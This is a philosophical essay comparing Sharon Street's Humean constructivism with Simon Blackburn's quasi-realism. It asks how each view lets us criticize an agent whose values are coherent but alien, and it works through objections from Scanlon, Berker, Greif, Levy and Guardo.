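# Humean constructivism and quasi-realism on criticizing alien values

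## What realism, expressivism and constructivism say about moral truth

Metaethics studies what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true, while normative ethics studies which acts are right. Defenders of two metaethical theories, Humean constructivism and quasi-realism, think that an explanation of morality should begin with creatures who care about things, and not with moral facts for those creatures to discover. Sharon Street, an American philosopher, defends Humean constructivism, the view that what an agent has reason to do depends on what follows from that agent's own values. Simon Blackburn, a British philosopher, has defended quasi-realism since the early 1980s. He holds that moral talk expresses attitudes, and that people who talk this way may still speak of moral truth and moral error. The two theories seem to have different implications for a person with perfectly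 consistent values who likes what the rest of us find monstrous.

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether pious acts are pious because the gods love them, or whether the gods love them because they are pious. We can likewise ask whether cruelty is wrong because we condemn it, or whether we condemn it because it is wrong. Berker (2020), in *Quasi-Dependence*, asks this about the sentence "Kicking dogs is wrong". If our condemnation makes the act wrong, a society that learned to enjoy kicking dogs would seem to have made it permissible. If the wrongness comes first, we need to explain what it is and how people came to notice it.

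### Realism

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, defines realism about value as the view that at least some truths about value or reasons hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. These attitudes include desires, feelings of approval and considered judgments about what is a reason for what. A truth that does not depend on anyone's evaluative attitudes is mind-independent. For realists, "Kicking dogs is wrong" works much as "Kicking dogs is noisy" does. The speaker ascribes a property to an act, and the sentence is true if the act has that property, even if everyone disagrees.

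Realists have to state this independence carefully, because some moral truths are about people's attitudes. Street's example is the claim that Hitler was morally depraved. Had Hitler valued peace and human rights, the claim would have been false, so in one way it does depend on what he valued. But realists hold that, given what Hitler did value, nobody's opinion of those values, including his own, affects whether the claim is true.

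Antirealists can also accept that people make moral mistakes. If someone is sure of a judgment that clashes with everything else they value, an antirealist can call it false because of that clash. On such a view, truth depends on the person's whole set of judgments rather than on any one of them, and Street counts the view as antirealist.

Realists disagree about what kind of property wrongness is. Non-naturalists think it can't be reduced to anything in nature and plays no part in causing events. Naturalists identify it with some natural property, much as water is identical with H2O, even if nobody can yet say which property it is. Street's definition of realism excludes some naturalists, such as Peter Railton, who ties a person's good to what that person would want to want if fully informed. Although this view appeals to facts, Street classes it as antirealist because it makes a person's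 good depend on what that person wants.

Realism fits the way people argue about cruelty, as if there were a right answer to find. Its critics object that it doesn't explain why moral facts have authority over us. If it is a fact that deception is wrong, why is a person who is about to deceive bound by that fact? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) attributes this objection to Christine Korsgaard, who argues that realists presuppose objective standards without showing why anyone should follow them.

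### Expressivism and the quasi-realist project

Expressivists think that a moral sentence gets its meaning from the practical attitude it expresses, not from a fact it describes, so they consider the search for a moral property a mistake. On their view, someone who says "Kicking dogs is wrong" voices disapproval of kicking dogs, a state of mind closer to a desire or an intention than to a belief. Voicing disapproval is different from reporting it, as "I disapprove of kicking dogs" does. That sentence is about the speaker and is true if the speaker does disapprove. Expressivists do not read the moral sentence as such a report, so they need not hold that wrongness consists in anybody's disapproval.

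A. J. Ayer and Charles Stevenson defended early versions of the view, known as emotivism. By about 1970 it was in retreat, which Blackburn, in an interview with Dall'Agnol (2002), *Quasi-Realism in Moral Philosophy*, attributes largely to an argument of Peter Geach's. People can use moral sentences without expressing an attitude. For example, a person can say "If kicking dogs is wrong, then kicking cats is wrong" without condemning either. Putting a boo or a hurray after the "if" produces gibberish. Yet the words must mean the same after "if" as they do on their own, or nobody could combine the conditional with "Kicking dogs is wrong" and conclude that kicking cats is wrong. J. L. Mackie responded that ordinary moral thought rests on an error, because people talk as though there were moral facts when there are none.

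Blackburn rejected both the retreat and the charge of error: "The talk is okay, it is the philosopher who is wrong." Quasi-realism is the project of showing that expressivists may speak of moral truth, error and mind-independence without believing in special moral facts. People talk as if there were a moral reality, hence the "quasi", but quasi-realists explain this talk using only attitudes and the uses people have for them. Richard Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectivism and Quasi-realism*, describes two ways to do this. On the "slow track", the quasi-realist works through the troublesome constructions one at a time, explaining, for example, what "if" does when it joins attitudes. On the "fast track", the quasi-realist shows that expressivists may use the word "true" and hopes that this will justify the other constructions as well.

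The fast track relies on minimalism about truth, the view that calling a claim true adds nothing substantial to making it. A minimalist who says "It is true that kicking dogs is wrong" commits herself to no more than if she had said "Kicking dogs is wrong", so anyone entitled to say the second is entitled to say the first. The word "true" is still useful because it lets a person endorse what a friend said without knowing what it was. But on this view it doesn't name a deep relation between sentences and the world that moral claims might lack.

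Blackburn gives knowledge a similarly practical reading. In the interview he claims to know that one should not be unkind to children, but only to believe, quite firmly, that there should be a minimum wage. An economist might talk him out of his belief about the minimum wage. Claiming knowledge signals, among other things, that one does not regard the matter as open in that way.

Expressivists can accept minimalism only up to a point. Blackburn concedes to Dall'Agnol that they need a robust notion of representation, on which "is square" represents how things are while "is wrong" works more like a plan. If philosophers come to read "represents" as thinly as minimalists read "true", expressivists lose the contrast between expressing and describing, a threat known as creeping minimalism. Streumer (2025) argues in *Quasi-Realism for Realists* that realists who reduce normative properties to natural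 ones can in turn copy the quasi-realist's moves, and that the remaining difference between the two camps is unimportant.

On Berker's reconstruction, the quasi-realist Blackburn takes "Kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" to mean "If we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong". Blackburn treats this conditional as a moral claim and rejects it as repugnant, because someone who accepted it would base their feelings about the kick on public opinion instead of the dog's pain. An expressivist therefore sounds like a realist on the question that was supposed to separate them. The usual objection is that the question can also be asked from outside morality, and that quasi-realists must then admit that wrongness depends on our attitudes. Blackburn denies that it can be asked from outside: "Talk of dependency is moral talk or nothing."

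Berker objects to an earlier step, the translation of "because" into "if". Suppose that an act is required if and only if it maximizes happiness. Then if a required act did not maximize happiness, it would not be required, and if it were not required, it would not maximize happiness. But the act is required because it maximizes happiness, and not the other way around. Conditionals that hold in both directions don't capture this one-way dependence, so quasi-realists have not yet said what claims of dependence mean. Berker proposes a repair that starts from another use of "because", which gives the basis of someone's attitude, as in "She dislikes him because he's an inveterate liar". He then notes a problem with the repair. A quasi-realist can still say that kicking dogs would be wrong even if everyone came to enjoy it, but Berker's objection means that this conditional does not fully answer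 Socrates.

### Constructivism, from justice to all reasons

Constructivists keep the idea that moral claims can be correct but change the account of what correctness is. The term entered moral theory with *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory* (Rawls 1980). Rawls was worried about citizens who disagree deeply but must live under common institutions. If each side claims to see a moral truth independent of them all, each can only accuse the other of failing to see it. Rawls proposed that they look for principles they could all accept, given how they conceive of themselves and their society.

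Rawls's device for finding such principles is the "original position", in which imagined people choose the basic rules of their society without knowing what place they will occupy in it, or what religion and political opinions they will hold. They know general facts about economics and politics, but none can tilt the rules in their own favor. The principles they would choose are the principles of justice. The procedure resembles a fair lottery, which has no rightful winner until the draw. It differs from a criminal trial, where the defendant's guilt or innocence is already a fact and a good trial is one that tends to discover it. Lenman (2012), in *Expressivism and Constructivism*, quotes at length a passage in which Rawls writes that apart from the procedure of construction "there are no moral facts".

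James Lenman takes this direction of explanation, on which following the procedure makes a result correct rather than tracking a correctness that was already there, to be one mark of constructivist views. Two others are that human beings can follow the procedure and that it addresses a practical problem. A further mark, which matters more for what came after Rawls, is that constructivists describe their procedures in terms that are already normative, such as "reasonable" or "free and equal". Rawls could do this because he aimed to construct principles of justice, not every value that went into the procedure. T. M. Scanlon's theory is similarly restricted. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if any principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it, but denies that people's reasons for rejecting principles are themselves constructed.

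Street wants to construct every truth about reasons, so the construction can't start from independent reasons. It can start only from what some agent already values. *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (Street 2010) therefore describes constructivism in terms of a practical standpoint rather than the usual procedure. This standpoint is the whole set of an agent's values and judgments about reasons, and the agent's reasons are whatever follows from it. Scanlon objects that this is circular, because testing judgments about reasons against one another takes further judgments about reasons, and the result is worth having only if those are sound. Lenman calls the objection powerful but finds nothing vicious in judgments that check each other, much as sailors at sea repair a boat while standing on it.

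Street's theory is about reasons, so "Kicking dogs is wrong" roughly translates to "a person has strong reason not to kick dogs." This is true of a person if it follows from her standpoint. She may kick dogs cheerfully and still be mistaken, because her other values, together with the facts about what dogs feel, may count decisively against it. Street takes a position between the view that we value things because they are valuable and the view that things are valuable because we value them. In Street's account, nothing was valuable before there was life. Then creatures began to value things, so in this sense valuing came first. But once they had elaborate systems of values, they could get particular questions of value wrong, and could come to value something because they recognized its worth.

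Kantian and Humean constructivists disagree about how much follows from a standpoint. Korsgaard, the leading Kantian, argues that anyone who values anything must, to be coherent, value humanity, meaning the capacity for rational choice, in themselves and in others. On her view, a Mafioso who lives by the mob's code therefore fails by a standard built into agency itself. Humean constructivists deny that any particular values follow from valuing as such. They think that an ideally coherent Caligula, a version of the Roman emperor whose aim is to maximize other people's suffering, is conceivable and would have reason to torture. Korsgaard calls her own view "procedural realism", and Schwartz and Velasco (2019) note that others have classed constructivism as a form of realism. By Street's definition, constructivism is not realist, because the truths it describes depend on evaluative attitudes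 taken as a whole.

### Two heirs of Hume

David Hume held that reason finds means to our ends but cannot by itself tell us which ends to have. Street's constructivism draws on this idea. If reason supplies no ends, an agent's reasons have to start from whatever that agent happens to care about, and different agents may care about very different things. Hume also held that moral distinctions come from sentiment, which he described as "gilding and staining" natural objects with colours borrowed from within. Blackburn's quasi-realism draws on this account of sentiment. We respond to a suffering dog with horror and then speak of the wrongness of what happened, and Blackburn defends our right to keep speaking that way.

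This shared inheritance leads to trouble with a coherent alien evaluator, an agent that makes no factual or logical mistake and whose values are consistent with each other but repugnant or strange to us. Street must say that Caligula, the standard example, has reason to torture. Blackburn can rank Caligula's sensibility below our own, but by standards that Caligula does not share. It is unclear whether either of them can criticize such an agent in a way that amounts to more than dislike.

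The other difficulty concerns our own values, which natural selection had a large part in shaping. Street argues that this leaves realists with a dilemma. Either our values match the independent moral truth by luck, or selection favoured ancestors who could perceive that truth, which Street thinks is bad science. The history of our values might then undermine moral belief itself, or only realism. Street's paper offers constructivism as one way out and, in a note, sets quasi-realism aside as occupying "an uneasy position" between the two sides. Blackburn says that cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone felt about it, which is the same kind of claim that gets realists into difficulty.

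## How Street derives reasons from an agent's own values

In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), the fullest statement of her theory, Street defines what it is for a fact X to give a person A a reason to do Y. X does so if the judgment that X is a reason for A to do Y "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons" (quoted in Lenman). Having the reason consists in that judgment passing this test. Street also assumes that claims about what is good, just or required translate into claims about reasons. Greif (2025) points out in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* that, if they do, a definition that covers all reasons also covers all of ethics.

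A's standpoint determines what reasons A has, whoever is speaking. If two friends argue about whether A has reason to emigrate, they are arguing about what A's values imply, even if their own values differ from A's and from each other's.

### Values and facts

The test takes two inputs, A's judgments about reasons and the non-evaluative facts. To value something, in Street's sense, is to take some fact to count in favor of some response. Street distinguishes this from desire with an example that Philosophical Disquisitions' *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010) recounts. A man will die unless a surgeon amputates his diseased leg. He can want both to live and to keep the leg, and neither want commits him to giving up the other. But if he judges that he has reason to go on living, he is committed to having a reason for the amputation, however little he wants it. The contrast depends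 on using "desire" narrowly, for something like a passing whim. Lenman reports Stephen Finlay's view that wanting an end already involves wanting the necessary means. Street could concede this without much loss, because she needs only a state of mind that commits a person to more than that person has noticed.

In Street's simplest case, one primitive creature values only its own survival and another values only its own death. Neither value is mistaken, because neither creature has another value to test it against. If both come across a poisonous plant, the first has a reason to leave it alone and the second has a reason to eat it, whether or not they know it is poisonous. A single value, together with the facts, is therefore enough to make some choices mistaken. Once a creature has several values, a value can be mistaken too, because it may fail when tested against the others.

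### The rules of the test

Street allows only rules in the test that she takes to belong to valuing as such, so that someone who knowingly broke them would not be valuing at all. She compares such a person to a "parent" with no children, who is not a parent at all rather than a bad one. If the test included a rule such as "only kind values count", that rule would be a normative truth that no standpoint had produced, and Street would become a realist about it.

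The most important of these rules concerns means and ends. Suppose a traveler says she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately and knows that flying is the only way, but insists that she has no reason at all to board a plane. Street thinks this traveler has only said the words about Rome, without making the judgment they express. Sankaran's *Two Essays on Constructivism* (2014) identifies two further rules. Nobody can judge, in full awareness, both that a fact is a reason for an act and that it is not. And someone who thinks that only facts of a certain kind are reasons for an act cannot count a fact as a reason for it if she recognizes that the fact is of another kind.

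Suppose a traveler judges that she must get to Rome but doesn't know that flying is the only way. Street argues that this judgment commits her to the necessary means, whatever they turn out to be. Her own judgments therefore imply that she has a reason to fly, and since they set the standard for her reasons, she does have one.

*Applications in Metaethics* (2013), Berker's handout for a Harvard seminar, contains an objection to the last of these steps. Suppose the traveler judges that her brother must get to Rome immediately. Her judgment commits her to thinking that he has a reason to board a plane. Street would agree that it doesn't follow that he has one, because on Street's view his reasons depend on his own values. An analysis of valuing can therefore show what people's judgments commit them to, but not that these commitments determine what reasons they themselves have. Berker calls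 that further claim a substantive normative assumption, of the sort that Street says she does without. The assumption may still be true, but if Berker is right, Street needs another way to support it, and her case depends heavily on her evolutionary argument against realism.

### "Follows from" and "would conclude"

Philosophy Etc (2009) describes Street as holding that our reasons are the ones we would take ourselves to have if we made our current judgments coherent, but adds that she rejects the label "ideal-judgment theory". She explains why with an analogy from baseball. A runner slides into second base before the fielder catches the ball. An ideal umpire would call him safe, but he is safe because of what happened on the field and the rules of the game, not because of what any umpire would say.

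In the same way, people's reasons follow from their values and the facts even if they never consider the question or would be too frightened to accept the answer. Sankaran notes that, on this view, a person can have a reason that nobody has noticed. A thirsty person who has never heard of H2O and would deny having a reason to drink it still has one. In *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012), Street writes that reasons follow from a standpoint "as a logical or instrumental matter".

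Street gives the example of Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else and sees no reason to buy a calculator. According to Street, the claim "Ann has reason to buy a calculator" follows from within Ann's point of view. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, think this can't be quite right. When Ann deliberates, she thinks about grass and calculators and ends with a decision, "to buy a calculator". A statement about her reasons isn't something she could decide to do. One could derive the statement from a general theory of valuing and a report of what Ann values, but that would be theoretical reasoning about Ann, and constructivists wanted normative truth to come from practical reasoning. Schwartz and Velasco therefore propose that the decision follows from Ann's attitudes, and that the sentence "Ann ought to buy a calculator"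 states that the decision follows from them.

They make this precise as follows. Let U be the set of a person S's attitudes. It contains beliefs, written as sentences, and plans, written as "to φ", where φ is some action. Write "U ⇒ to φ" for "U practically entails φ-ing". Then:

- U ⇒ to φ if and only if S does φ in every possible world in which all the beliefs in U are true and S carries out all the plans in U.
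- "S ought to φ" is true if and only if U ⇒ to φ.

Ann's set contains the plan "to count blades of grass" and the beliefs that she needs a calculator for this and can buy one. There is no world in which these beliefs are true and she carries out the plan without buying a calculator, so she ought to buy one.

Attitudes seldom settle a choice so strictly. Someone who wants to get to Amarillo, far to the north, could drive, take the bus, hitchhike or walk. Schwartz and Velasco therefore add a ranking D, which orders the options by how well they satisfy the attitudes in U. In this looser sense, S ought to φ if S does φ in every top-ranked option. If driving alone ranks highest, the traveler ought to drive. If driving and the bus tie for highest, he ought to do one or the other, but neither in particular.

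"Has reason to" is weaker than "ought to". S has a reason to φ if φ-ing raises the probability of some state of affairs P that S values (Pr(P | φ) > Pr(P)). Walking north slightly improves the traveler's chances of reaching Amarillo, so he has some reason to walk even though he ought to drive.

Schwartz and Velasco use this apparatus to answer R. Jay Wallace's question about what gives the means-ends rule its authority. If the rule comes from an agent's own values, an agent with other values might escape it. If it is a normative truth in its own right, constructivists have left a normative truth unconstructed. If it isn't normative, it is unclear why anyone should obey it. Schwartz and Velasco accept that the rule isn't normative and deny that this is a problem. They hold that "If you intend to get to Amarillo and believe that you must go north to get there, you ought to go north" is true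 because of what "ought" means. Someone with that intention and belief who stays at home violates the requirement to go north, and there is no further requirement to obey the rule. They draw a comparison with Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the tortoise. The tortoise won't draw a conclusion until Achilles adds a premise saying that it follows, then asks for another premise saying that this one suffices, and so never concludes anything.

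### Two people who ignore foreigners

Marta holds that suffering is a reason to help whoever is suffering. She gives money to a hospital in her town but refuses to give any to a hospital abroad, because she falsely believes that foreigners suffer much less than her neighbors do. To test her judgment "I have no reason to help foreigners," we set it aside and look at the rest of her standpoint, which includes the judgment that suffering is a reason to help. Since people abroad in fact suffer as much as people in her town, it follows that Marta has a reason to help them. She is wrong by her own standard, and would be even if everyone she knew shared her belief and she never found out it was false. If foreigners did suffer less, she would still have some reason to help them, but a weaker one.

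Marta may also think she owes more to people who live near her. In that case, she might have most reason to give to the local hospital first. But a preference for neighbors doesn't imply that she has no reason to help foreigners.

Suppose that Marta plans to relieve any serious suffering that she can relieve cheaply, and that a small donation is her only way to relieve some of it abroad. In every world where this is true and she carries out her plan, she donates, so she ought to donate. However, in Schwartz and Velasco's notation, U contains the agent's beliefs, and Marta believes that there is no serious suffering abroad. In some worlds where that belief is true, she carries out her plan and keeps her money. Their definition of "ought", taken literally, therefore doesn't imply that she ought to donate. Street's theory does, because it applies Marta's values to the facts rather than to her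 beliefs. To state the theory in this notation, we have to replace Marta's false beliefs in U with the truth about the same matters.

Ines makes the same donations as Marta for a different reason. She takes the suffering of her compatriots to be a reason to help, but has no such attitude to anyone else's suffering. She knows exactly how much people suffer abroad. She doesn't value fairness, a good reputation, a quiet conscience or anything else that helping them would promote, and none of her plans requires it. Her judgment that she has no reason to help foreigners doesn't conflict with anything else in her standpoint, and learning more about foreign hospitals wouldn't change it. On Street's theory, then, Ines has no reason to donate abroad and isn't making a mistake.

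Street accepts results of this kind. She writes in the 2012 paper that if someone had "entered the world with a radically different set of values", their reasons would have been radically different too. An ideally coherent Caligula is like Ines but has a crueler aim. Street expects such cases to be rare because humans share much of their nature, but she regards this as a contingent fact about us.

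The theory has odder consequences when standpoints change. Greif imagines a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who deeply regrets having joined, although he has learned no new facts about the people he used to hate. On Street's theory, if he was really a racist at heart and nothing in his old standpoint counted decisively against joining, he had no conclusive reason not to join, and his present belief that he did is false. Greif thinks a theory of reasons should allow him to be right. Street can still say that he now has reason to make amends and to warn others. Greif also grants that the man may have suppressed other strong values at the time, such as kindness, and that these may have given him conclusive reason not to join. The objection still applies to someone who had no such values, as it would to Ines if she later came to care about foreigners.

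Greif also considers values that people give up by mistake. Suppose that Marta, through muddled reasoning, persuades herself that she was wrong to care about suffering everywhere, and her standpoint comes to resemble Ines's. Her reasons now follow from the new standpoint, so her mistake has removed her reason to care about suffering everywhere, unless the rest of her standpoint still supports the value she dropped. Greif concludes that the theory blurs the line between normative truth and falsity. That seems too strong, since at each moment there is still a difference between what follows from her standpoint and what doesn't, though it is strange that an error can cancel an obligation if it lasts.

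### When values conflict

A conflict between two judgments doesn't determine which one the agent should give up. It seemed obvious that Marta's concern about suffering should defeat her refusal to help. But perhaps she has despised foreigners since childhood, and this contempt affects more of her life than her concern about suffering does.

Street looks first to the agent's own views about trade-offs. A smoker, Alex, values both his cigarettes and his future health, and has some view about how much of one is worth giving up for the other. That view may itself fail the test. If Alex has ambitious plans for his seventies that depend on good health, he may be giving his health too little weight. Greif replies that if Alex hears all this, says "To hell with it!" and keeps smoking, we can't tell whether he is still giving his health too little weight or has changed his values, so Street isn't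 entitled to call his choice a mistake. But if Alex is still saving for those plans, he probably still cares about them, and even where the evidence can't settle the question, there may be a fact about whether he has made a mistake or changed his values.

When an agent's views about trade-offs don't settle a conflict between her judgments, Street appeals to depth. A woman judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her and conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Her judgment about health prevails because she holds it more strongly and it lies closer to the center of her web of judgments. By the same rule, if Marta's contempt for foreigners is deeper than her concern about suffering, her general principle about suffering fails.

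The rule about depth does not seem to be part of valuing as such. Greif describes a smoker, Joe, who cares more about his health than about smoking but gives priority to his enjoyment of smoking. Joe may be irrational, but he clearly still values things. Street answers in a footnote that the rule adds no new value, because the question is about this agent's reasons and we should identify an agent with her strongest and most central values. Berker responds that this is itself a substantive view about how a person's identity bears on her reasons.

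Berker seems to be right. Two philosophers could agree about what valuing is and still disagree about whether one strong value outweighs several weaker ones. Greif gives the example of a closeted lesbian whose sexuality conflicts with her religion, her fear of rejection and her other moral views. Schwartz and Velasco's ranking D has a similar gap, since they say only that some rough ranking is implicit in deliberation and that it doesn't depend on the values it ranks. So Street's claim to use only the rules of valuing is sound for simple cases of means and ends, but looks doubtful for many hard choices.

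When neither judgment is deeper, Street allows that the agent may face a real dilemma, though she suspects that many apparent dilemmas come from ignorance of the facts. In a real dilemma, the agent may have to make what Street calls a radical choice, which is a choice made for no reason.

Yair Levy argues in *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* that Street's theory leaves even trivial questions unsettled. A diner judges that she ought to have lunch. She also judges that she ought to choose the soup over the salad and that she ought to choose the salad over the soup, knowing that she can't have both. By Street's rules, neither conflicting judgment is genuine, so neither gives her a reason. The rule about means doesn't help, because it covers only necessary means, and neither dish is necessary for having lunch. She seems to have no reason to order either, although both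 are tasty and filling.

Street could extend the rule to sufficient means, which would give the diner a reason for each dish. But suicide is a sufficient means of ending hunger, so the extended rule would give every hungry person a reason to kill themselves. Some philosophers accept this and say that the reason is too weak to mention. Levy replies that a person may judge, as deeply as she judges anything, that she has no such reason, and that Street in particular can't let a weak implied reason override that judgment.

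Schwartz and Velasco's definitions handle the diner better. The soup and the salad each make lunch more probable, so she has a reason for each, and if they tie in the ranking she ought to have one or the other. The ranking is essential because there is no world in which someone carries out contradictory plans, so on the strict definition every action would follow trivially from them. But their definition of "has reason to" also gives the hungry person a reason to die. Levy's diner is a strange case because she knowingly affirms a plain contradiction, whereas someone who merely can't decide what to order has made neither judgment. Street's rules do have a gap, but it will affect few people.

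### Scanlon's charge of circularity

Reflective equilibrium is the state people reach by adjusting their general principles and particular judgments until the two fit together. Many philosophers use this process to find out what we have reason to do. Street goes further and holds that surviving in reflective equilibrium makes a judgment correct.

Scanlon (2012), in *The appeal and limits of constructivism*, accepts the method but rejects this further step. He argues that it makes Street's account circular. The judgments a person makes on the way to equilibrium, for instance that one consideration outweighs another or that a principle has to go, must be sound if the result is to tell her what she has reason to do. Street can't explain their soundness by saying that they belong to the result, because the result depends on them. When Marta gives up her contempt and keeps her concern about suffering,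 Street still has to explain why this was right and the reverse would have been wrong.

Lenman would escape the argument by treating judgments about reasons as desires, broadly understood, which turns the view into a form of expressivism. Street could instead say that the holism is benign, which is Lenman's own answer to the simpler worry that each judgment about reasons is tested against others of the same kind. No judgment has to be established first, because each is tested against all the others, as many philosophers think beliefs about the world are. Street's distinction between what follows and what someone would conclude strengthens the reply. Scanlon treats the test as a series of decisions, each of which must be sound, but on Street's account the relations between judgments hold whether or not anybody carries out the test. This reply works well for the traveler to Rome, whose reason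 to fly depends only on her end and the facts, but less well when the outcome depends on which of two values is deeper. Deciding what counts as depth looks like making one more judgment about reasons, and Scanlon can ask what makes that judgment sound.

A related worry is that Street defines reasons in terms of judgments about reasons, when we would expect to need the idea of a reason first, just as we have to know what fish are before we can understand what a judgment about fish is. She answers that with reasons the order is reversed. She holds that taking something to count in favor of something else is a primitive state of mind, and that the idea of a reason comes from it. Lenman finds this unstable, and here too he recommends expressivism.

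Sankaran discusses a third version, due to Dale Dorsey. If "This judgment withstands scrutiny" is itself a normative claim, then it is true only if it too withstands scrutiny, and so on without end. Schwartz and Velasco answer that whether a set of attitudes entails an action is a question about possible worlds, not a normative question, so the regress never starts.

### Is constructivism true from every standpoint?

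Street has made one exception, for constructivism itself, to the Humean claim that no conclusion about reasons follows from every standpoint. She argues that her Darwinian dilemma gives anyone, whatever they value, conclusive reason to give up realism about practical reasons and become a constructivist. Guardo argues in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* that this exception is inconsistent with the rest of her view.

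Street is a constructivist about reasons for belief as well as reasons for action, so she holds that what a person has reason to believe also depends on that person's standpoint. But her argument against realism relies on norms of belief. One is that if you accept premises that make a conclusion very likely, you should accept that the conclusion is very likely. Another is that we should choose between scientific hypotheses by the usual criteria, such as parsimony and explanatory power. Guardo imagines Shannon, who follows the first norm except when the conclusion would make her severely depressed. If our ancestors could not track an independent moral truth, realism implies that most of our value judgments are probably wrong, which would depress Shannon severely. From her standpoint she has no reason to draw that conclusion, so Street's argument fails for her.

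On Street's view, the traveler who won't board a plane doesn't really judge that she must get to Rome. Guardo doesn't think Street can similarly reply that Shannon doesn't really have beliefs, because Shannon reasons normally most of the time and is peculiar only about conclusions that would make her ill. It is even less plausible that a creature must accept our criteria for choosing between scientific hypotheses to have any beliefs at all.

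Guardo doesn't think losing the exception makes Street's argument much less persuasive, since the realists she is arguing with accept both norms. But Street also used the exception to answer a charge of triviality. If constructivism is right, every judgment about practical reasons is true or false only relative to a standpoint. If constructivism is itself such a judgment, the same applies to it, and realists can say that it is false from their standpoint. Street answered that it is true from their standpoint too. Without the exception, she could still say this about every actual realist, and Guardo reports that she was inclined to do so.

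Guardo prefers to deny that constructivism is a judgment about practical reasons in the relevant sense. Whether someone likes chocolate affects whether she has reason to eat a cookie, but "She likes chocolate" isn't a judgment about what she has reason to do. Likewise, constructivism affects which judgments about people's reasons are true, because it is a thesis about how to evaluate those judgments, but it isn't itself a judgment about what any particular person has reason to do. This seems the better answer, since it doesn't depend on which realists happen to exist. It also means that constructivism could be true without qualification even if Shannon has no reason to believe it.

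## How Blackburn ranks moral sensibilities as better or worse

On Street's theory, Ines makes no mistake when she ignores foreigners, because nothing in her own standpoint counts against it. Blackburn starts with the people who judge her. He thinks they may use their own standards to call her way of responding worse than theirs. They may also judge themselves by the same standards.

### Facts in, attitudes out

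Blackburn uses "sensibility" to mean a person's settled way of responding to situations with attitudes such as approval and disapproval. He treats it as a function that takes factual descriptions as inputs and gives attitudes, including moral judgments, as outputs. Ross and Turner (2005), in *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complacency*, explain that the inputs are beliefs and perceptions, which represent the world as the person takes it to be. The outputs are closer to desires and represent the world as the person would like it to be.

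Blackburn (2004), in *Liberalism, Religion, and the Sources of Value*, illustrates the difference between inputs and outputs with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper carries a list of things to buy, and a detective follows him, listing what he puts in his bag. If a list doesn't match the bag, the detective should correct his list, but the shopper should change what is in the bag. Inputs are like the detective's list, and outputs are like the shopper's.

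S(d) is the attitude that a sensibility S produces in response to d, a factual description of a situation. In one of Blackburn's examples, a bully at a boarding school teases a shy newcomer called Jimmy. Here d includes the facts that Jimmy frightens easily and hesitates when others treat him roughly. We respond to d with disapproval and the bully with enjoyment, so S(d) differs although d is the same. If d included the word "cruel", the bully could reject the description, and we would no longer be comparing two responses to the same thing.

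Blackburn uses this separation against John McDowell, who thinks that a moral judgment both detects a moral feature of a situation and motivates the person who makes it. Blackburn objects that this view gives the bully a perfect defence, because he "just sees" that the teasing is fine and can dismiss his critics as blind. If we keep facts and attitudes apart, we can ask whether a situation with these features deserves this response.

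Ross and Turner, who broadly share Blackburn's view of moral judgment, don't think that separating description from response gives him an advantage over McDowell. Blackburn says that a sensibility is no "simple chute or conveyor belt", because more general concerns, such as wanting people not to suffer, come between the description and the response. Blackburn and McDowell both think people acquire these concerns from their culture and can change them. McDowell also thinks training can open people to features they had missed, as it can teach a listener to hear jazz as more than noise. Ross and Turner seem to be right that Blackburn's bully is no easier to persuade than McDowell's. But the separation still lets us make the comparisons that the ranking depends on, by giving two sensibilities the same input and comparing the results.

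People can also take attitudes to attitudes, including their own. In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Blackburn invented a small language for this, which the philosopher Mark Schroeder describes. "B!(lying)" expresses disapproval of lying. Vertical bars turn the expression into a name for the attitude, so that a speaker can approve or disapprove of it in turn. A semicolon indicates that one attitude brings another with it, and "H!" expresses approval. "If lying is wrong, so is getting your little brother to lie" then becomes:

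H!( |B!(lying)| ; |B!(getting your little brother to lie)| )

In Blackburn's first answer to Geach's problem about "if", someone who says "If lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong" approves of sensibilities in which disapproval of lying brings with it disapproval of getting one's brother to lie. So this answer was already a way of evaluating sensibilities.

In *Truth in Ethics*, Wright (1995) objects that this analysis makes a logical failure look like a moral one. Suppose a woman disapproves of lying and approves of combining that attitude with disapproval of getting her brother to lie, but has no objection to getting him to lie. On Blackburn's analysis, she lacks an attitude that she would approve of having, so she fails to live up to her values. But someone who accepts both premises of a valid argument and rejects the conclusion seems irrational in a much cruder way. Blackburn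 has since proposed other analyses of "if". The objection still matters for the ranking because coherence is one of its standards, and an expressivist needs to explain why incoherence seems a different kind of fault from coldness or immaturity.

### The standards and who applies them

According to Blackburn, one sensibility can be better than another because it is better informed or more sensitive, mature, imaginative or coherent. We often call it an improvement when someone learns how farmers raise pigs and stops approving of cheap bacon, or when someone nurses a dying parent and becomes less ready to condemn those who ask for help to die.

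Calling it an improvement when someone becomes more knowledgeable, imaginative, sensitive or mature is already a moral judgment. A psychologist could report that one man knows more about pain than another, and imagines it more vividly, without ranking the two. A skilled torturer might have both the knowledge and the imagination. If we say that this knowledge ought to have made him gentler, we are judging how knowledge should affect people. "Sensitive" and "mature" usually express praise already. When a recruit stops flinching at the sight of blood, his sergeant may say that he has matured while his sister thinks he has lost something, even if they agree about everything that has happened to him.

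Blackburn thinks we can rank moral sensibilities only by using our own. In *Blackburn's Wittgenstein*, Hossein Khani cites Blackburn's remark that nobody can pass a verdict without using the parts of the mind that enable people to pass verdicts. Blackburn bases his picture of moral improvement on an image from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared people revising their beliefs to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea. The sailors can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. In the same way, a woman may rely on her sympathy to criticize her ambition, and later rely on her sense of fairness to criticize her sympathy if she finds that it extends only to people she likes. She can revise each of her standards, but she can't set them all aside at once, because she needs some of them to judge the others.

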